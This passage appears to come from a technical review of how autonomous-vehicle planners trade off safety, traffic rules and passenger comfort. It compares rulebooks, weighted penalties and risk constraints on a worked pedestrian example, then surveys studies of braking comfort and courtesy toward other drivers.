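They compared the two methods in simulations based on recorded traffic. In one scenario, another vehicle cut in ahead of the car and braked to join a traffic jam. Reaching the destination on time ranked above keeping to the lane, so the car should have moved into the free lane. Lexicographic Descent made that move in 14 of 15 variants, while the level-by-level planner stayed behind the jam in all 15. Lexicographic Descent's result was better under the ranking in 13 variants. In the other two, it briefly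 broke the speed limit or ended up on the shoulder. Mostly because of those two variants, its average violation of the top rule, collision avoidance, was higher than the level-by-level planner's.

By the last of the 480 search steps in this test, each rule weighed only about 2.2 times as much as the one below it. Penlington and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.001 on each rule when they compared results, so even their scoring needed a tolerance to produce ties.

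Hajieghrary and colleagues explain why modest ratios between weights can be enough. When the car can meet all its limits, each weight mainly has to exceed the shadow price of its own limit. Engineers often rely instead on the gaps between weights to enforce the ranking, using weights such as 100, 10 and 1 for safety, law and comfort. In the earlier braking example, the car's best braking was 5, the comfort limit was 3 and the shadow price was 4. With a comfort weight of 1, the car brakes at 4.5 and exceeds the comfort limit to serve its driving objective, however large the safety weight is. In simulated driving, nine of eleven types of scenario needed nearly equal weights. In some cases the comfort weight had to be at least about 89, while the usual rule of thumb sets it at 10.

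These results hold for linear penalties in convex problems but not for squared penalties, which always let the car slightly exceed a limit that restricts it. Even correct weights soon stop reproducing the ranking, because the shadow prices change with the traffic. Hajieghrary and colleagues found that weights that worked at one moment had typically failed by the next moment they checked. They suggest using the weights until a monitor detects signs of failure, then returning to level-by-level planning, but their monitor missed some failures.

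### Does strict priority ignore size?

A ranking takes account of how badly a plan breaks each rule, but it never lets a large breach of a lower rule outweigh a small breach of a higher one. In an example of how a rulebook can handle liability, Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause. The car therefore hits an obstacle in its lane if the alternative is to swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Taken literally, the same ranking would also make the car accept a fatal crash caused by someone else to avoid scratching a bumper through its own fault. The example is not nuTonomy's actual specification, but any strict ranking of two kinds of harm has the same consequence.

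Thresholds help only if some plan can meet them. Suppose the limit on collision risk is one in a million, but the road is icy and no plan comes close. One plan has a risk of 20.00 in a million. Another lowers it to 19.99 but brakes so hard that it may injure the passengers. If passenger injuries from braking count only under comfort, max{risk − γ, 0} favours the second plan. Bins would treat the two risks as equal unless a bin edge fell between them. A designer could also move injuries from braking into the top rule, but would then have to weigh them against injuries from collisions.

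Strict priority without thresholds guarantees that safety comes first, as its defenders say, but it lets tiny differences in safety decide almost everything. With thresholds, safety comes first only until the risk falls to γ. In Wongpiromsarn's merging test, the worst 5% of 200 simulated cases is 10 cases. A path that overlapped another car by 15 cm in one of those cases and not at all in the other nine would have an average overlap of 1.5 cm across the 10. It would therefore satisfy the collision rule, and the planner could choose it over a collision-free path that was slightly less comfortable. A designer can prevent this by ranking collision risk a second time, above comfort and with a stricter threshold, but then has to justify two thresholds.

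The case for explainability is stronger. Wongpiromsarn proves that if another plan has a lower excess risk than the chosen one on some rule, it must do worse in at least some possible situations on a rule that ranks no lower. A company can therefore always point to a rule that favours the car's choice. With a weighted sum, the explanation may be only that many small terms added up to a lower total. But even with a rulebook, an explanation that cites a difference of 0.01 in a million is unlikely to satisfy an injured passenger, and the company still has to defend the ranking. Chang and colleagues use human judgements to defend it. Their algorithm starts with a default ranking of groups of rules and swaps priorities where this brings the rulebook closer to people's preferences between recorded drives. They also expect that different driving situations may need different rankings.

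## Does the formulation change what the car does? One decision worked four ways

An example from Wongpiromsarn is small enough to work through by hand with each of the four methods. A car is travelling at the speed limit of 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a two-lane road, and 25 metres ahead a group of people is walking along the pavement beside its lane. The car has four options:

- carry on at 15 m/s in the middle of its lane
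- slow gently, at 1 m/s²
- brake hard, at 4.5 m/s², which stops it in exactly 25 metres
- move over by 1 metre at the same speed, which leaves enough room to miss anyone who steps into the road

### Why slowing down raises the risk

The example allows for four kinds of pedestrian behaviour:

| What happens on the pavement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody enters the road, whatever the car does | 0.98 |
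| Someone enters the road whatever the car does, for instance by tripping | 0.001 |
| Someone crosses if the car slows at all | 0.009 |
| Someone crosses only if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s² | 0.01 |

If the car carries on, it hits someone with a probability of 0.001. If it slows gently, some people think it is giving way, and the probability of hitting someone rises to 0.001 + 0.009 = 0.01. If it brakes hard, someone enters the road with a probability of 0.02, but the car stops before reaching them.

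Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely but 22% less severe. The example scores severity by the square of the impact speed, which is proportional to the car's kinetic energy. Braking at 1 m/s² over 25 metres reduces the impact speed from 15 m/s to 13.2 m/s, so the score falls from 225 to 225 − 2 × 1 × 25 = 175.

Studies of pedestrians support the direction of this effect. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) cites findings that people read a lower speed as a sign that a vehicle is yielding, especially when it is close. In human data that *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) uses for comparison, people started crossing sooner when a fast vehicle braked earlier and stopped farther away. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) examined 284 vehicle approaches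 on real roads and found that pedestrians tended to cross only when the vehicle slowed down.

The figure of 0.009 is an assumption that none of these findings supports, and the example depends heavily on it. Slowing gently lowers the average squared impact speed only if it raises the collision probability by a factor of less than 225 / 175, or about 1.29. This would require people who cross because the car slows to appear in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 encounters, but the example assumes 90. A planner that did not model how its own movements affect pedestrians would use a probability of 0.001 for both manoeuvres and wrongly rate slowing gently as safer.

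### The scores

The rulebook for this example has four rules. Avoiding collisions ranks highest, and keeping to the lane comes second. Helping traffic flow and keeping passengers comfortable come last, and neither ranks above the other.

| Manoeuvre | Collision probability | Squared speed in a collision | Metres out of lane | Lowest speed, m/s below the limit | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
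| Carry on | 0.001 | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 0.01 | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake hard | 0 | none | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Move over | 0 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the collision score is uncertain, so the methods for handling uncertainty matter only for that score. The thresholds for traffic flow and comfort are zero throughout.

### With a chance constraint

Suppose the car's probability of hitting a pedestrian must not exceed 0.001. Carrying on just meets this limit and breaks no other rule, so the car carries on. Raising the limit to 0.01 would also permit slowing gently, but the car would still carry on because carrying on holds up traffic less.

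If the limit is even slightly below 0.001, the car must either brake hard or move over, depending on the lane threshold. If it may leave its lane by less than 1 metre, it brakes hard, because lane keeping ranks above traffic flow and comfort. If it may leave by 1 metre or more, it moves over, because doing so no longer breaks a rule.

A tiny change in the limit can therefore make the car stop abruptly instead of driving past. The risk estimate is unlikely to be precise enough to justify such a sharp change. Even with records of 100,000 comparable passes, the standard error on a probability of 0.001 would be about 10% of its value.

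### With a CVaR limit

The collision score is zero when the car hits nobody. For the two manoeuvres that can lead to a collision, its CVaR is:

- carry on: 0.225 / (1 − α) for α up to 0.999, and 225 above that
- slow gently: 1.75 / (1 − α) for α up to 0.99, and 175 above that

The car slows gently only if the limit γ allows that and rules out carrying on, so slowing gently must have the lower CVaR. This requires 0.225 / (1 − α) to exceed 175, so α must be above 174.775 / 175, or about 0.99871.

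Wongpiromsarn gives this condition on α, but two more are necessary. The limit γ must be at least 175 and below the CVaR of carrying on. The lane threshold must be under 1 metre, or the car will move over instead. At α = 0.999, a limit of 200 works because the CVaR is 175 for slowing gently and 225 for carrying on. At α = 0.9988, the CVaR of carrying on is only 187.5, so the car carries on under the same limit.

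The formulation alone can change the decision here. With a threshold of 200 for the squared impact speed, a chance constraint with δ = 0.001 lets the car carry on, because the score exceeds 200 with a probability of exactly 0.001. The matching CVaR limit, with α = 0.999, rules out carrying on, so the car slows gently.

This hardly seems an improvement. The average squared impact speed over all cases is 0.225 for carrying on and 1.75 for slowing gently, nearly eight times as much. At α = 0.999, the worst 0.1% of cases for slowing gently contains only collisions, so its CVaR is 175 and would stay at 175 even if every pass ended in a collision. A limit of 200 also means accepting an impact at 48 km/h in the worst cases while rejecting one at 54 km/h. A designer who wanted to protect pedestrians would set the limit much lower, and with any limit below 175 the car brakes hard or moves over.

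A limit can also be too high to have any effect. In the simulations from *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), hitting a pedestrian had a penalty of 8. The car stopped before the crossing when the risk threshold was 0.1, 1 or 5, leaving less room as the threshold rose. When the threshold was 10, it hit the pedestrian. A CVaR limit of 225 or more would likewise have no effect in Wongpiromsarn's example, because no collision there scores above 225.

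### With prices

Now suppose the planner adds up the expected violations, with weights w₁ for collisions, w₂ for leaving the lane, w₃ for holding up traffic and w₄ for discomfort. The totals are:

- carry on: 0.225w₁
- slow gently: 1.75w₁ + 1.77w₃
- brake hard: 15w₃ + 12.25w₄
- move over: w₂

Subtracting the first total from the second gives 1.525w₁ + 1.77w₃, which cannot be negative if the weights are nonnegative. Slowing gently can therefore never have the lowest total on its own, and it ties with carrying on only if w₁ and w₃ are both zero. This is because carrying on is better on both of the scores that differ. Slowing gently has no advantage over carrying on once the planner averages over all cases, unlike the middle of the three braking plans discussed earlier, which beat each alternative on something.

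Giving the car more braking rates to choose from would make little difference here. With these probabilities, braking at any rate up to about 4.3 m/s² gives a higher expected squared impact speed than not braking.

Depending on the weights, the car can choose any of the other three manoeuvres. Moving over ranks above carrying on if w₂ is less than 0.225w₁, which means that a collision at 15 m/s counts as more than 1,000 times as bad as being 1 metre out of lane. Someone has to decide whether that ratio is right.

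The result about slowing gently holds for weights on *expected violations*, but not for every soft penalty. Suppose the penalty covers only the part of the squared impact speed above 200. The expected excess is then 0.001 × 25 = 0.025 for carrying on and zero for slowing gently. The car slows gently if w₁ is more than about 71 times w₃ and w₂ is more than 1.77 times w₃. The threshold makes this possible because it excludes an impact at 13.2 m/s from the penalty.

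### What the priority order does

The table combines different limits on collisions with two lane thresholds, using the example's ranking.

| Limit on collisions | Lane threshold below 1 m | Lane threshold of 1 m or more |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at most 0.001 | carry on | carry on or move over (tied) |
| Probability at most 0.0009 | brake hard | move over |
| CVaR at α = 0.999, at most 200 | slow gently | move over |
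| CVaR at α = 0.999, at most 100 | brake hard | move over |

In the first row, the order of the rules makes no difference, because carrying on meets every threshold. The order matters when every manoeuvre misses at least one threshold. In the second row, with the lower lane threshold, the car brakes hard because lane keeping ranks above traffic flow and comfort. If those two ranked above lane keeping, it would move over. The lack of a ranking between traffic flow and comfort doesn't matter here, because braking hard is the worst manoeuvre on both.

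With all the thresholds at zero, the car brakes hard. Braking hard and moving over both avoid any collision, but only braking hard keeps the car in its lane. The car would brake this way whenever it met a similar group on the pavement, although if it carried on it would hit someone only once in 1,000 passes. This rulebook and the one in the first row both put safety first, but they lead to opposite behaviour because they define acceptable safety differently.

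### What each formulation asks people to supply

The four methods require different kinds of judgement as well as different numbers:

| Formulation | Judgement people must supply | Numbers the designer must set |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | A yes-or-no line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes | Threshold γ, tolerated probability δ, and the period it covers |
| CVaR limit | An interval scale, showing how much worse one outcome is than another | Level α, and a limit γ on the average of the worst outcomes |
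| Soft penalty | Exchange rates between goals, and an interval scale for each | A weight for each goal, and a threshold if small violations are free |
| Lexicographic order or rulebook | A ranking of the requirements, and an order of outcomes within each | Usually a threshold or tolerance for each requirement, and a risk measure where outcomes are uncertain |

The ranking may need more numbers in practice than any of the others, though it looks the least demanding. For a single manoeuvre, the rulebook in Wongpiromsarn's highway-merging test needed 13 numbers in addition to the ranking: four thresholds, three tail levels, five constants that define the violation scores, and one weight.

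Some of these numbers are easy to overlook because they are part of a scale. The pedestrian example treats 1 m/s² as comfortable braking, while the merging test uses 3 m/s². Using 3 m/s² in the pedestrian example would lower the discomfort score for braking hard from 12.25 to 2.25. The ranking would still give the same decisions, but a planner that gave discomfort a weight might switch to braking hard.

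### How often would it matter on real roads?

The example shows that the formulation can change the decision, but four invented scenarios cannot show how often this happens. They also leave out things that could reverse the result. The car follows one manoeuvre throughout, whereas a real car that had already slowed down could brake harder when someone stepped out. The scenarios also have no oncoming traffic, which makes moving over look safer than it may be. Wongpiromsarn based the example on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla swerved around a person who had fallen into the road and hit an oncoming car.

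Hajieghrary and colleagues used recorded traffic to compare a weighted planner with one that followed a strict ranking. In the median scenario, the two planners matched in 99% of time steps on whether the car obeyed the rule against overlapping another vehicle. But in a separate set of runs, only 19% of the weighted planner's overlap episodes matched one under the strict ranking. Better-chosen weights raised this to 44%. The match across time steps is high largely because most time steps are uneventful. The low match between episodes probably overstates the effect of the formulation, since two cars whose paths diverge early will face different situations later.

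Another comparison, in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), used 150 recorded Waymo scenes. Replacing strongly separated penalty weights with equal ones lowered average compliance with safety and traffic rules by about 0.9 percentage points. How the planner compared with the recorded human driver also depended on which rules were scored. It did worse than the human in 44 scenes when the score covered all 25 rules, two of which rewarded following the human's path, and in 30 scenes when the score covered only the 16 safety and traffic rules that did not depend on that path.

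Standard benchmark scores already contain a formulation, so they are not a neutral way to compare formulations. *MomADv2* (2026) describes the NAVSIM benchmark score as a set of hard penalties multiplied by a weighted average of softer terms. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses a similar score, with weights of 0.3 for progress, 0.2 for comfort and 0.5 for resemblance to human driving. It tested five sets of weights, and the same model came first under all of them. This is reassuring for comparing models, but it does not show whether individual driving decisions would stay the same.

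A direct test would have all four methods choose from the same options. *AlpaSafe* (2026) provides a template, although it compares a learned selection rule with a default choice and a random one. All three choose from the same eight candidate trajectories, whose simulated outcomes are already recorded. In one case, the learned rule picks the only candidate without a safety failure, while the other two picks end in collisions that are the car's fault.

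The same design could compare the four formulations:

1. Sample moments at random from driving logs, with a separate sample of difficult encounters.
2. Give every method the same candidate trajectories, violation scores and simulated futures, in which other road users respond to the car.
3. Tune each method on separate logs until all four produce the same average travel time, so that differences do not merely reflect how cautious each one is.
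4. Count how often the methods choose differently, and compare this with how often each method's choice changes when its own numbers vary within a defensible range.

If the car's choices varied more within each formulation than between formulations, designers should focus more on the numbers than on the formulation. The results should list the outcome for each rule separately, since any combined score would favour some formulations over others.

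Besides logs, the second step would need a model of how pedestrians respond, checked against experiments that vary how a vehicle approaches. As *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* acknowledges, logs cannot show what a pedestrian would have done if the driver had not slowed down. In the pedestrian example, if the model put the chance of someone crossing in response to gentle slowing at 0.0002 instead of 0.009, slowing gently would be safer than carrying on.

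## Can a comfort limit be read off what passengers feel?

A designer setting a comfort limit would naturally start with what passengers feel. Several published standards already give figures for acceleration and jerk, so the designer might hope that someone has already worked out the limit.

| Standard | What it covers | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 22179 | Adaptive cruise control | Speeding up 2 to 4 m/s², braking 3.5 to 5 m/s², braking jerk 2.5 to 5 m/s³, depending on speed |
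| UN Regulation No. 79 | Lane keeping in cars and vans | Sideways acceleration 3 m/s², sideways jerk 5 m/s³ averaged over half a second |
| UN Regulation No. 79 | Lane changes that the driver requests | Sideways acceleration 1 m/s² beyond what the bend produces, same jerk limit |
| ISO 2631-1 | Vibration of the whole body | Comfort bands, no limit |

Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows for the car ahead, while a driver watches the road and can take over. The current standard for it is ISO 15622, which replaced ISO 22179 in 2018. De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, report the limits in ISO 22179 and note that the standard gives no experimental grounds for them. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, doubt that the limits in ISO 15622 suit cars whose users have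 no control.

UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering, sets lane-keeping limits that apply while a driver holds the wheel. Their stated purpose is to keep the driver able to steer and to avoid unexpected movements. The manufacturer chooses a maximum sideways acceleration for each speed range, up to 3 m/s² for a car.

AVERE, a European association for electric vehicles, proposed raising that figure to 4 m/s² at speeds up to 80 km/h, except in heavy rain or near-freezing weather. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2019) collects the minutes of the UN working party that discussed the proposal. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) describes a compromise that would have allowed 4 m/s² up to 60 km/h and then lowered the limit steadily to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h. The United Kingdom and the European Commission supported a change. The Netherlands objected that drivers might rely on the system too much or lose track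 of which mode it was in, and AVERE withdrew the proposal in 2021. The recorded arguments concern safety and drivers' behaviour, and none appears to address how 3 or 4 m/s² feels to a passenger.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) records that in March 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted amendments that open Regulation No. 79 to automated driving systems, including cars without manual controls. Those cars have no steering wheel, so the original reason for the 3 m/s² limit doesn't apply to the people in them.

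ISO 2631-1 comes closest to a comfort standard. It deals with vibration, such as the shaking of a bus seat, and an annex lists likely reactions in public transport:

| Vibration, m/s² | Likely reaction |
|---|---|
| Below 0.315 | Not uncomfortable |
| 0.315 to 0.63 | A little uncomfortable |
| 0.5 to 1 | Fairly uncomfortable |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | Uncomfortable |
| 1.25 to 2.5 | Very uncomfortable |
| Above 2 | Extremely uncomfortable |

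These figures are averages over time that give some frequencies more weight than others, so a designer can't compare them directly with peak braking. The bands also overlap, so even this standard has no sharp boundaries between levels of discomfort. A vibration of 0.9 m/s², for example, is both "fairly uncomfortable" and "uncomfortable". According to the standard, a vibration that people find unacceptable in one situation may also be pleasant or exhilarating in another.

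### Measuring discomfort on a moving platform

De Winkel and colleagues wanted firmer figures for the short pushes typical of car travel. They seated 23 university staff and students, one at a time, in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform. The participants kept their eyes closed while the platform pushed them forwards, backwards, left or right. Each pulse was a push one way followed by an equal push the other way. The acceleration followed a smooth sine wave in some pulses and rose and fell in straight lines in others.

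Peak accelerations ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s², and planned peak jerks from 0.5 to 15 m/s³. The platform could move only about half a metre from its centre, so the researchers had to drop every pulse with a jerk of 0.5 m/s³ and others that combined low jerk with high acceleration. That left 34 of the 72 planned pulses, and each participant felt all 34 in four directions.

Participants rated the pulses by magnitude estimation. They first felt an average pulse, which counted as 100, and then gave each new pulse a number in proportion, so one that felt twice as uncomfortable scored 200. Afterwards they wrote down the number they would give to each of seven labels, from "excellent" to "terrible". The researchers used these answers to convert the ratings to a common scale from 1 to 7.

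They then fitted a separate straight-line model to each person's ratings. For the median participant, the model accounted for 75% of the variation. Acceleration mattered most, and discomfort rose with it for 22 of the 23 people, typically by about 2.4 points for each extra 1 m/s². Sideways pulses generally felt worse than forward ones. Jerk had a small and inconsistent effect. Higher jerk went with less discomfort for 12 people and more for 6. Pulses with higher jerk were also shorter, and some participants said that the briefest ones hardly bothered them, while others disliked the stronger kick.

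When used as the only predictor of a person's ratings, the vibration method in ISO 2631 accounted for 24% of the variation for the median participant, compared with 61% for the same standard's model of shocks to the spine and 64% for a model of how people sense motion. Over the frequencies in this experiment, the vibration method predicts more discomfort as frequency rises, but participants reported less. Comparing these three models with de Winkel and colleagues' own is a little unfair, because they built theirs from these ratings and included the direction of the push. Still, a designer who applied the vibration method to braking and lane changes would get poor predictions of discomfort.

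### A slope or a step

A natural threshold would show up as a jump, with discomfort rising sharply at some acceleration. De Winkel and colleagues checked their results with a second model, which assumes only that the seven labels are in order. It gives the highest peak acceleration for each label, here for forward sine-wave pulses with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³:

| Label | Highest peak acceleration |
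|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 m/s² |
| Very good | 0.56 m/s² |
| Good | 0.89 m/s² |
| So-so | 1.23 m/s² |
| Bad | 1.89 m/s² |
| Very bad | 2.12 m/s² |

The limits are 0.10 m/s² lower for backward pulses, which begin with a push in the same direction as braking, and 0.25 m/s² lower for sideways pulses. If discomfort jumped at some acceleration, the upper limits of several labels would be close together there. The closest two, 1.89 and 2.12 m/s², are 0.23 m/s² apart, and 2.12 m/s² is higher than the strongest pulse anyone felt.

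This is only weak evidence against a step. The experiment used six peak accelerations, 0.25 to 0.35 m/s² apart, and both models assume discomfort changes smoothly, so neither could have revealed a jump. The table also combines people, which can hide individual thresholds. Suppose ten passengers each switch from content to unhappy at a sharp limit, one at 1.0 m/s², one at 1.1 and so on up to 1.9. The share of unhappy passengers still climbs gradually, from a tenth to all of them. A group average can't distinguish them from ten people whose discomfort grows steadily.

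De Winkel and colleagues suggest that 1.23 m/s², the top of the "so-so" range, may serve as the threshold for acceptable acceleration. "So-so" is a reasonable cutoff, but a designer could choose a different one. A designer who wanted rides to feel "good" would stop at 0.89 m/s², and one who wanted only to avoid "very bad" would stop at 1.89 m/s², more than twice the limit for "good".

The table's figures also depend on a choice of probability. They assume log-odds of 0.5, which means a 62% chance that a typical participant would give a pulse that label or a better one. If the designer wanted a 90% chance of "so-so" or better, the study's typical coefficients would put the limit at about 0.9 m/s² instead of 1.23.

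In Johan Förstberg's research on Swedish trains in 2000, which de Winkel and colleagues summarize, about 20% of passengers reported discomfort at a sideways acceleration of 0.84 m/s², and 50% at 1.18 m/s². A railway that wants a limit from these figures still has to decide what share of passengers it will allow to be uncomfortable, much as a designer using a chance constraint has to choose δ.

### Braking in a real car

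According to the simulator study, a peak of 1.5 m/s² is "bad", but riders in a real car found it comfortable. The test-track study by Horn and colleagues, which compared braking in one step and in two, included a third profile that peaked at 1.5 m/s². On a scale from 1 to 7, riders gave this profile an average comfort rating above 6, as they did the two profiles that peaked at 1.0 m/s². The differences between the three fell just short of statistical significance.

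The ratings were so near the top of the scale that they left little room for differences to appear, but the rankings did show one. Riders ranked the gentler two-step profile first significantly more often than the harder one, which some called "sporty" or "jerky". So they could tell 1.0 from 1.5 m/s² and tended to prefer the lower value, but they found both comfortable. A designer who relied on the rankings might set a stricter limit than one who relied on the ratings.

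The conflict with the simulator study is more likely to come from how quickly the braking built up than from Horn and colleagues' riders being able to see the road. On half the drives, the riders were playing a game on a phone and looked at the road only about 7% of the time, and this made no significant difference to their comfort ratings. Braking in the car built up at 0.3 to 1.0 m/s³, whereas the simulator's thresholds are for a jerk of 8 m/s³. At that jerk, a sine-wave pulse peaking at 1.23 m/s² is over in about one second, including the push back the other way. The simulator's platform had no room for a slow build-up to 1.5 m/s², so its results are a poor guide to comfort in ordinary car braking.

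Even among studies of automated cars, Horn and colleagues found that the peak braking people received well ranged from 0.5 m/s² in one study to 1.3 m/s² in others. In a 2016 study by Scherer and colleagues, participants preferred a braking profile that peaked at 1.35 m/s² to a gentler one that peaked at 0.81 m/s². They thought the gentler one started braking too soon, although the study could not separate the effect of a profile's shape from that of its peak. A limit on peak braking could therefore forbid the profile they preferred while permitting the gentler one.

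Being in control appears to matter even more. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues had people brake for a yellow light themselves, the boundary between the best rating and the next was 4.07 m/s². For the passive participants in the simulator, the upper limit for "excellent" was 0.28 m/s². The studies used different labels and different kinds of braking, so the ratio means little, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold.

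### Jerk depends on how you measure it

Published limits for jerk vary more than those for acceleration. According to a 1976 survey of public transport, passengers were unlikely to accept more than 2.94 m/s³. Half of Förstberg's train passengers were uncomfortable at 0.6 m/s³. Some participants in de Winkel and colleagues' study barely minded 15 m/s³ if it was brief.

Much of this may come from measurement. Engineers usually calculate jerk from recorded acceleration, which exaggerates noise, so they smooth the signal first. Förstberg filtered it in two ways. One gave comfort thresholds of 0.84 m/s² for acceleration and 0.42 m/s³ for jerk, and the other gave 0.52 m/s² and 1.18 m/s³. The second pair allows less acceleration but almost three times as much jerk.

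The half-second average in UN Regulation No. 79 has a similar effect. Suppose a car jolts sideways for 0.3 seconds, with its acceleration rising and falling in straight lines at 15 m/s³ and peaking at 1.1 m/s² in each direction. Its average jerk over any half second is at most 1.1 / 0.5 = 2.2 m/s³, so it passes a limit of 5 m/s³ even though its peak jerk is three times that limit. The measurement method also matters for acceleration limits. A proposed amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* specified the filters and sampling rate that inspectors should use when they test sideways acceleration.

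### Asking passengers where the line is

A designer could ask passengers whether a ride is acceptable instead of asking them to rate it on a scale. Peng, Hajiseyedjavadi and Merat (2022), in *A comparison of two methodologies for subjective evaluation of comfort*, compared the two methods in two simulator studies at the University of Leeds with 24 people in each. In one study, participants pressed one of two buttons to say whether the car's driving was safe, natural and comfortable. In the other, they rated comfort and naturalness separately from −5 to +5. Both methods produced more positive than negative answers for every driving style, and most of the positive ratings were 3 or 4.

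Peng and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no answers can be useful if people give them often enough during the drive. Such answers would be enough for a chance constraint. But the studies used different driving styles, roads and questions, and nobody judged the same ride with both a rating and a yes-or-no answer. To compare the answers, the researchers counted every rating above 0 as a yes. They chose that dividing line themselves, and a passenger who rates a ride +1 might well have pressed "no".

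The wording of the question may matter as well. De Winkel and colleagues asked about discomfort, while Horn and colleagues asked for a rating between uncomfortable and comfortable. *Understanding and Improving User Comfort in Automated Driving* (Peng, 2024) draws on a workshop in which experts identified several aspects of discomfort that differed from those of comfort. If comfort and discomfort are not simply opposites, a limit that prevents discomfort may still allow rides that nobody would call comfortable.

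### Passengers differ, and stay different

*Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* (Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a person's discomfort is stable enough to design for. Twenty-eight people aged 20 to 72 went through simulated automated drives and repeated the test a year later. They pressed a hand-held lever harder the more uncomfortable they felt, giving a continuous score from 0 to 100.

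People varied widely in how much discomfort they reported, but their order stayed roughly the same. The rank correlation between the two years was 0.71 for an identical drive through a city. It was 0.82 for a drive in which the car repeatedly closed in on a truck, even though the car came closer in the second year (2.7 metres instead of 9.2) and average discomfort rose substantially. The same people tended to remain the most sensitive, but their limits may still have shifted. Part of the stability may also come from how people use the lever to report discomfort. Seven participants never pressed it on the first city drive, and four of them never pressed it on the second either.

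Low trust in automated cars before the test was the best predictor of discomfort, with correlations between trust and discomfort ranging from −0.24 to −0.53. Women and younger people also tended to report more discomfort. These patterns are tentative, because only three of the 28 correlations with personal characteristics were statistically significant, and one or two would probably be so by chance.

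The simulator in this study did not move, so participants felt no braking. They still reported discomfort at roadworks and on the approach to red lights, perhaps because they weren't sure the car had noticed the roadworks or the lights. No limit on acceleration or jerk would remove that kind of discomfort. Beggiato and colleagues suggest the car could announce that it has seen the light and is about to slow down. They also recommend letting passengers select a driving style, so each person could have a different limit. A regulator or a shared vehicle would still need a way to combine those limits.

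### Discovering a limit or choosing one

More than one study supports deriving a comfort limit from what passengers feel. In the 1976 survey, steady accelerations of 1.08 to 1.47 m/s² were judged probably acceptable. Half of the Swedish train passengers were uncomfortable at 1.18 m/s², and the "so-so" range in the simulator ended at 1.23 m/s². Figures from different decades and vehicles seem to be converging on similar values.

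However, that agreement depends on which figures one compares. Someone with higher standards could compare the 20% figure from the trains, 0.84 m/s², with the top of "good" in the simulator, 0.89 m/s², and find an equally close match at accelerations almost 30% lower. The studies agree fairly well about how discomfort grows with acceleration, but this doesn't determine how much discomfort is too much.

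The evidence so far therefore suggests that passengers' perceptions give a curve, and that someone has to choose a point on it. The curve does narrow the choice. None of these passenger studies gives a reason to call braking at 3 m/s² comfortable, and riders in a real car were happy with 1.5 m/s², so a limit for ordinary braking probably belongs between 1 and 2 m/s². Within that range, the designer has to weigh comfort against other goals, such as safety. In Rothenhäusler and colleagues' simulations, tighter comfort limits came with more collisions. Even if discomfort rose sharply at some point on the curve, the designer would still have to decide whether avoiding it was worth more collisions.

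An experiment could still usefully test whether passengers' judgments of braking jump at particular rates. Passengers would ride in a real car that brakes for several seconds at a time, at rates from 0.5 to 3.0 m/s² in increments of 0.1, about the smallest difference people can feel. Each person would experience ten stops at each rate, or 260 in total, spread over several sessions. After each stop, they would rate the braking and say whether it would be acceptable on an everyday trip. Researchers would then test, for each person separately, whether a curve with a jump predicts new answers better than a smooth one.

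Researchers should repeat the test weeks later and vary the reason for braking, such as a traffic light or a person in the road. If a passenger's discomfort always jumps at the same braking rate, a designer could measure that person's limit. If the jump moves with the question asked or the reason for braking, the designer would have to decide which answer to use.

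## How much room and priority should a car give others?

A passenger who dislikes the ride may be able to select a gentler driving style, but people outside the car have no say in how it drives around them. The car burdens them when it follows too closely, squeezes into a small gap, takes its turn early or blocks the road. This burden is harder to measure than braking because it depends on what would have happened to them otherwise.

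### Courtesy as a cost to someone else

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, measured courtesy by how much worse off the automated car makes another driver:

courtesy cost = max(0, C − C_alt)

Here C is the other driver's cost under the car's plan, including lost speed and jerky movements. C_alt is the lowest cost that driver could have had in some alternative situation. The planner multiplies the courtesy cost by a weight, λ_c, and adds it to the car's own cost. The car gets no credit for leaving the other driver better off than in the alternative, because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

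Sun and colleagues considered three alternatives for comparison: the automated car is absent, it does whatever helps the other driver most, or it carries on as before. The choice can determine who goes first. Suppose a driver wants to turn right into a road where an automated car is approaching from the left. If the car carries on, she waits 4 seconds. If it slows, she can go at once, but the car loses 3 seconds. Suppose also that λ_c is 1 and only delay counts. Compared with an empty road, carrying on delays her by 4 seconds, so the car slows. Compared with the car carrying on as before, it causes her no extra delay, so the car goes first. In their simulation of this situation, the car behaved the same way under each comparison. Someone therefore has to decide who has priority before the formula can be used to measure courtesy.

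In simulated lane changes, a higher courtesy weight λ_c made the car leave a larger gap in front of the other driver, or merge behind if that driver was going fast enough. With a high enough weight, a car facing a blocked lane reversed to hold up the vehicle behind it, so that an oncoming driver could pass undisturbed. Courtesy to one person can therefore mean obstructing another, and Sun and colleagues concede that the maneuver may not be practical on real roads.

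They then tested whether human drivers act as if they care about courtesy. They took 153 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 in California, used 100 to infer what the drivers were trying to achieve, and predicted the other 53. Including the courtesy cost brought the predicted paths much closer to the real ones. This is good evidence that drivers, at least on that road, respond to the burden they impose on others.

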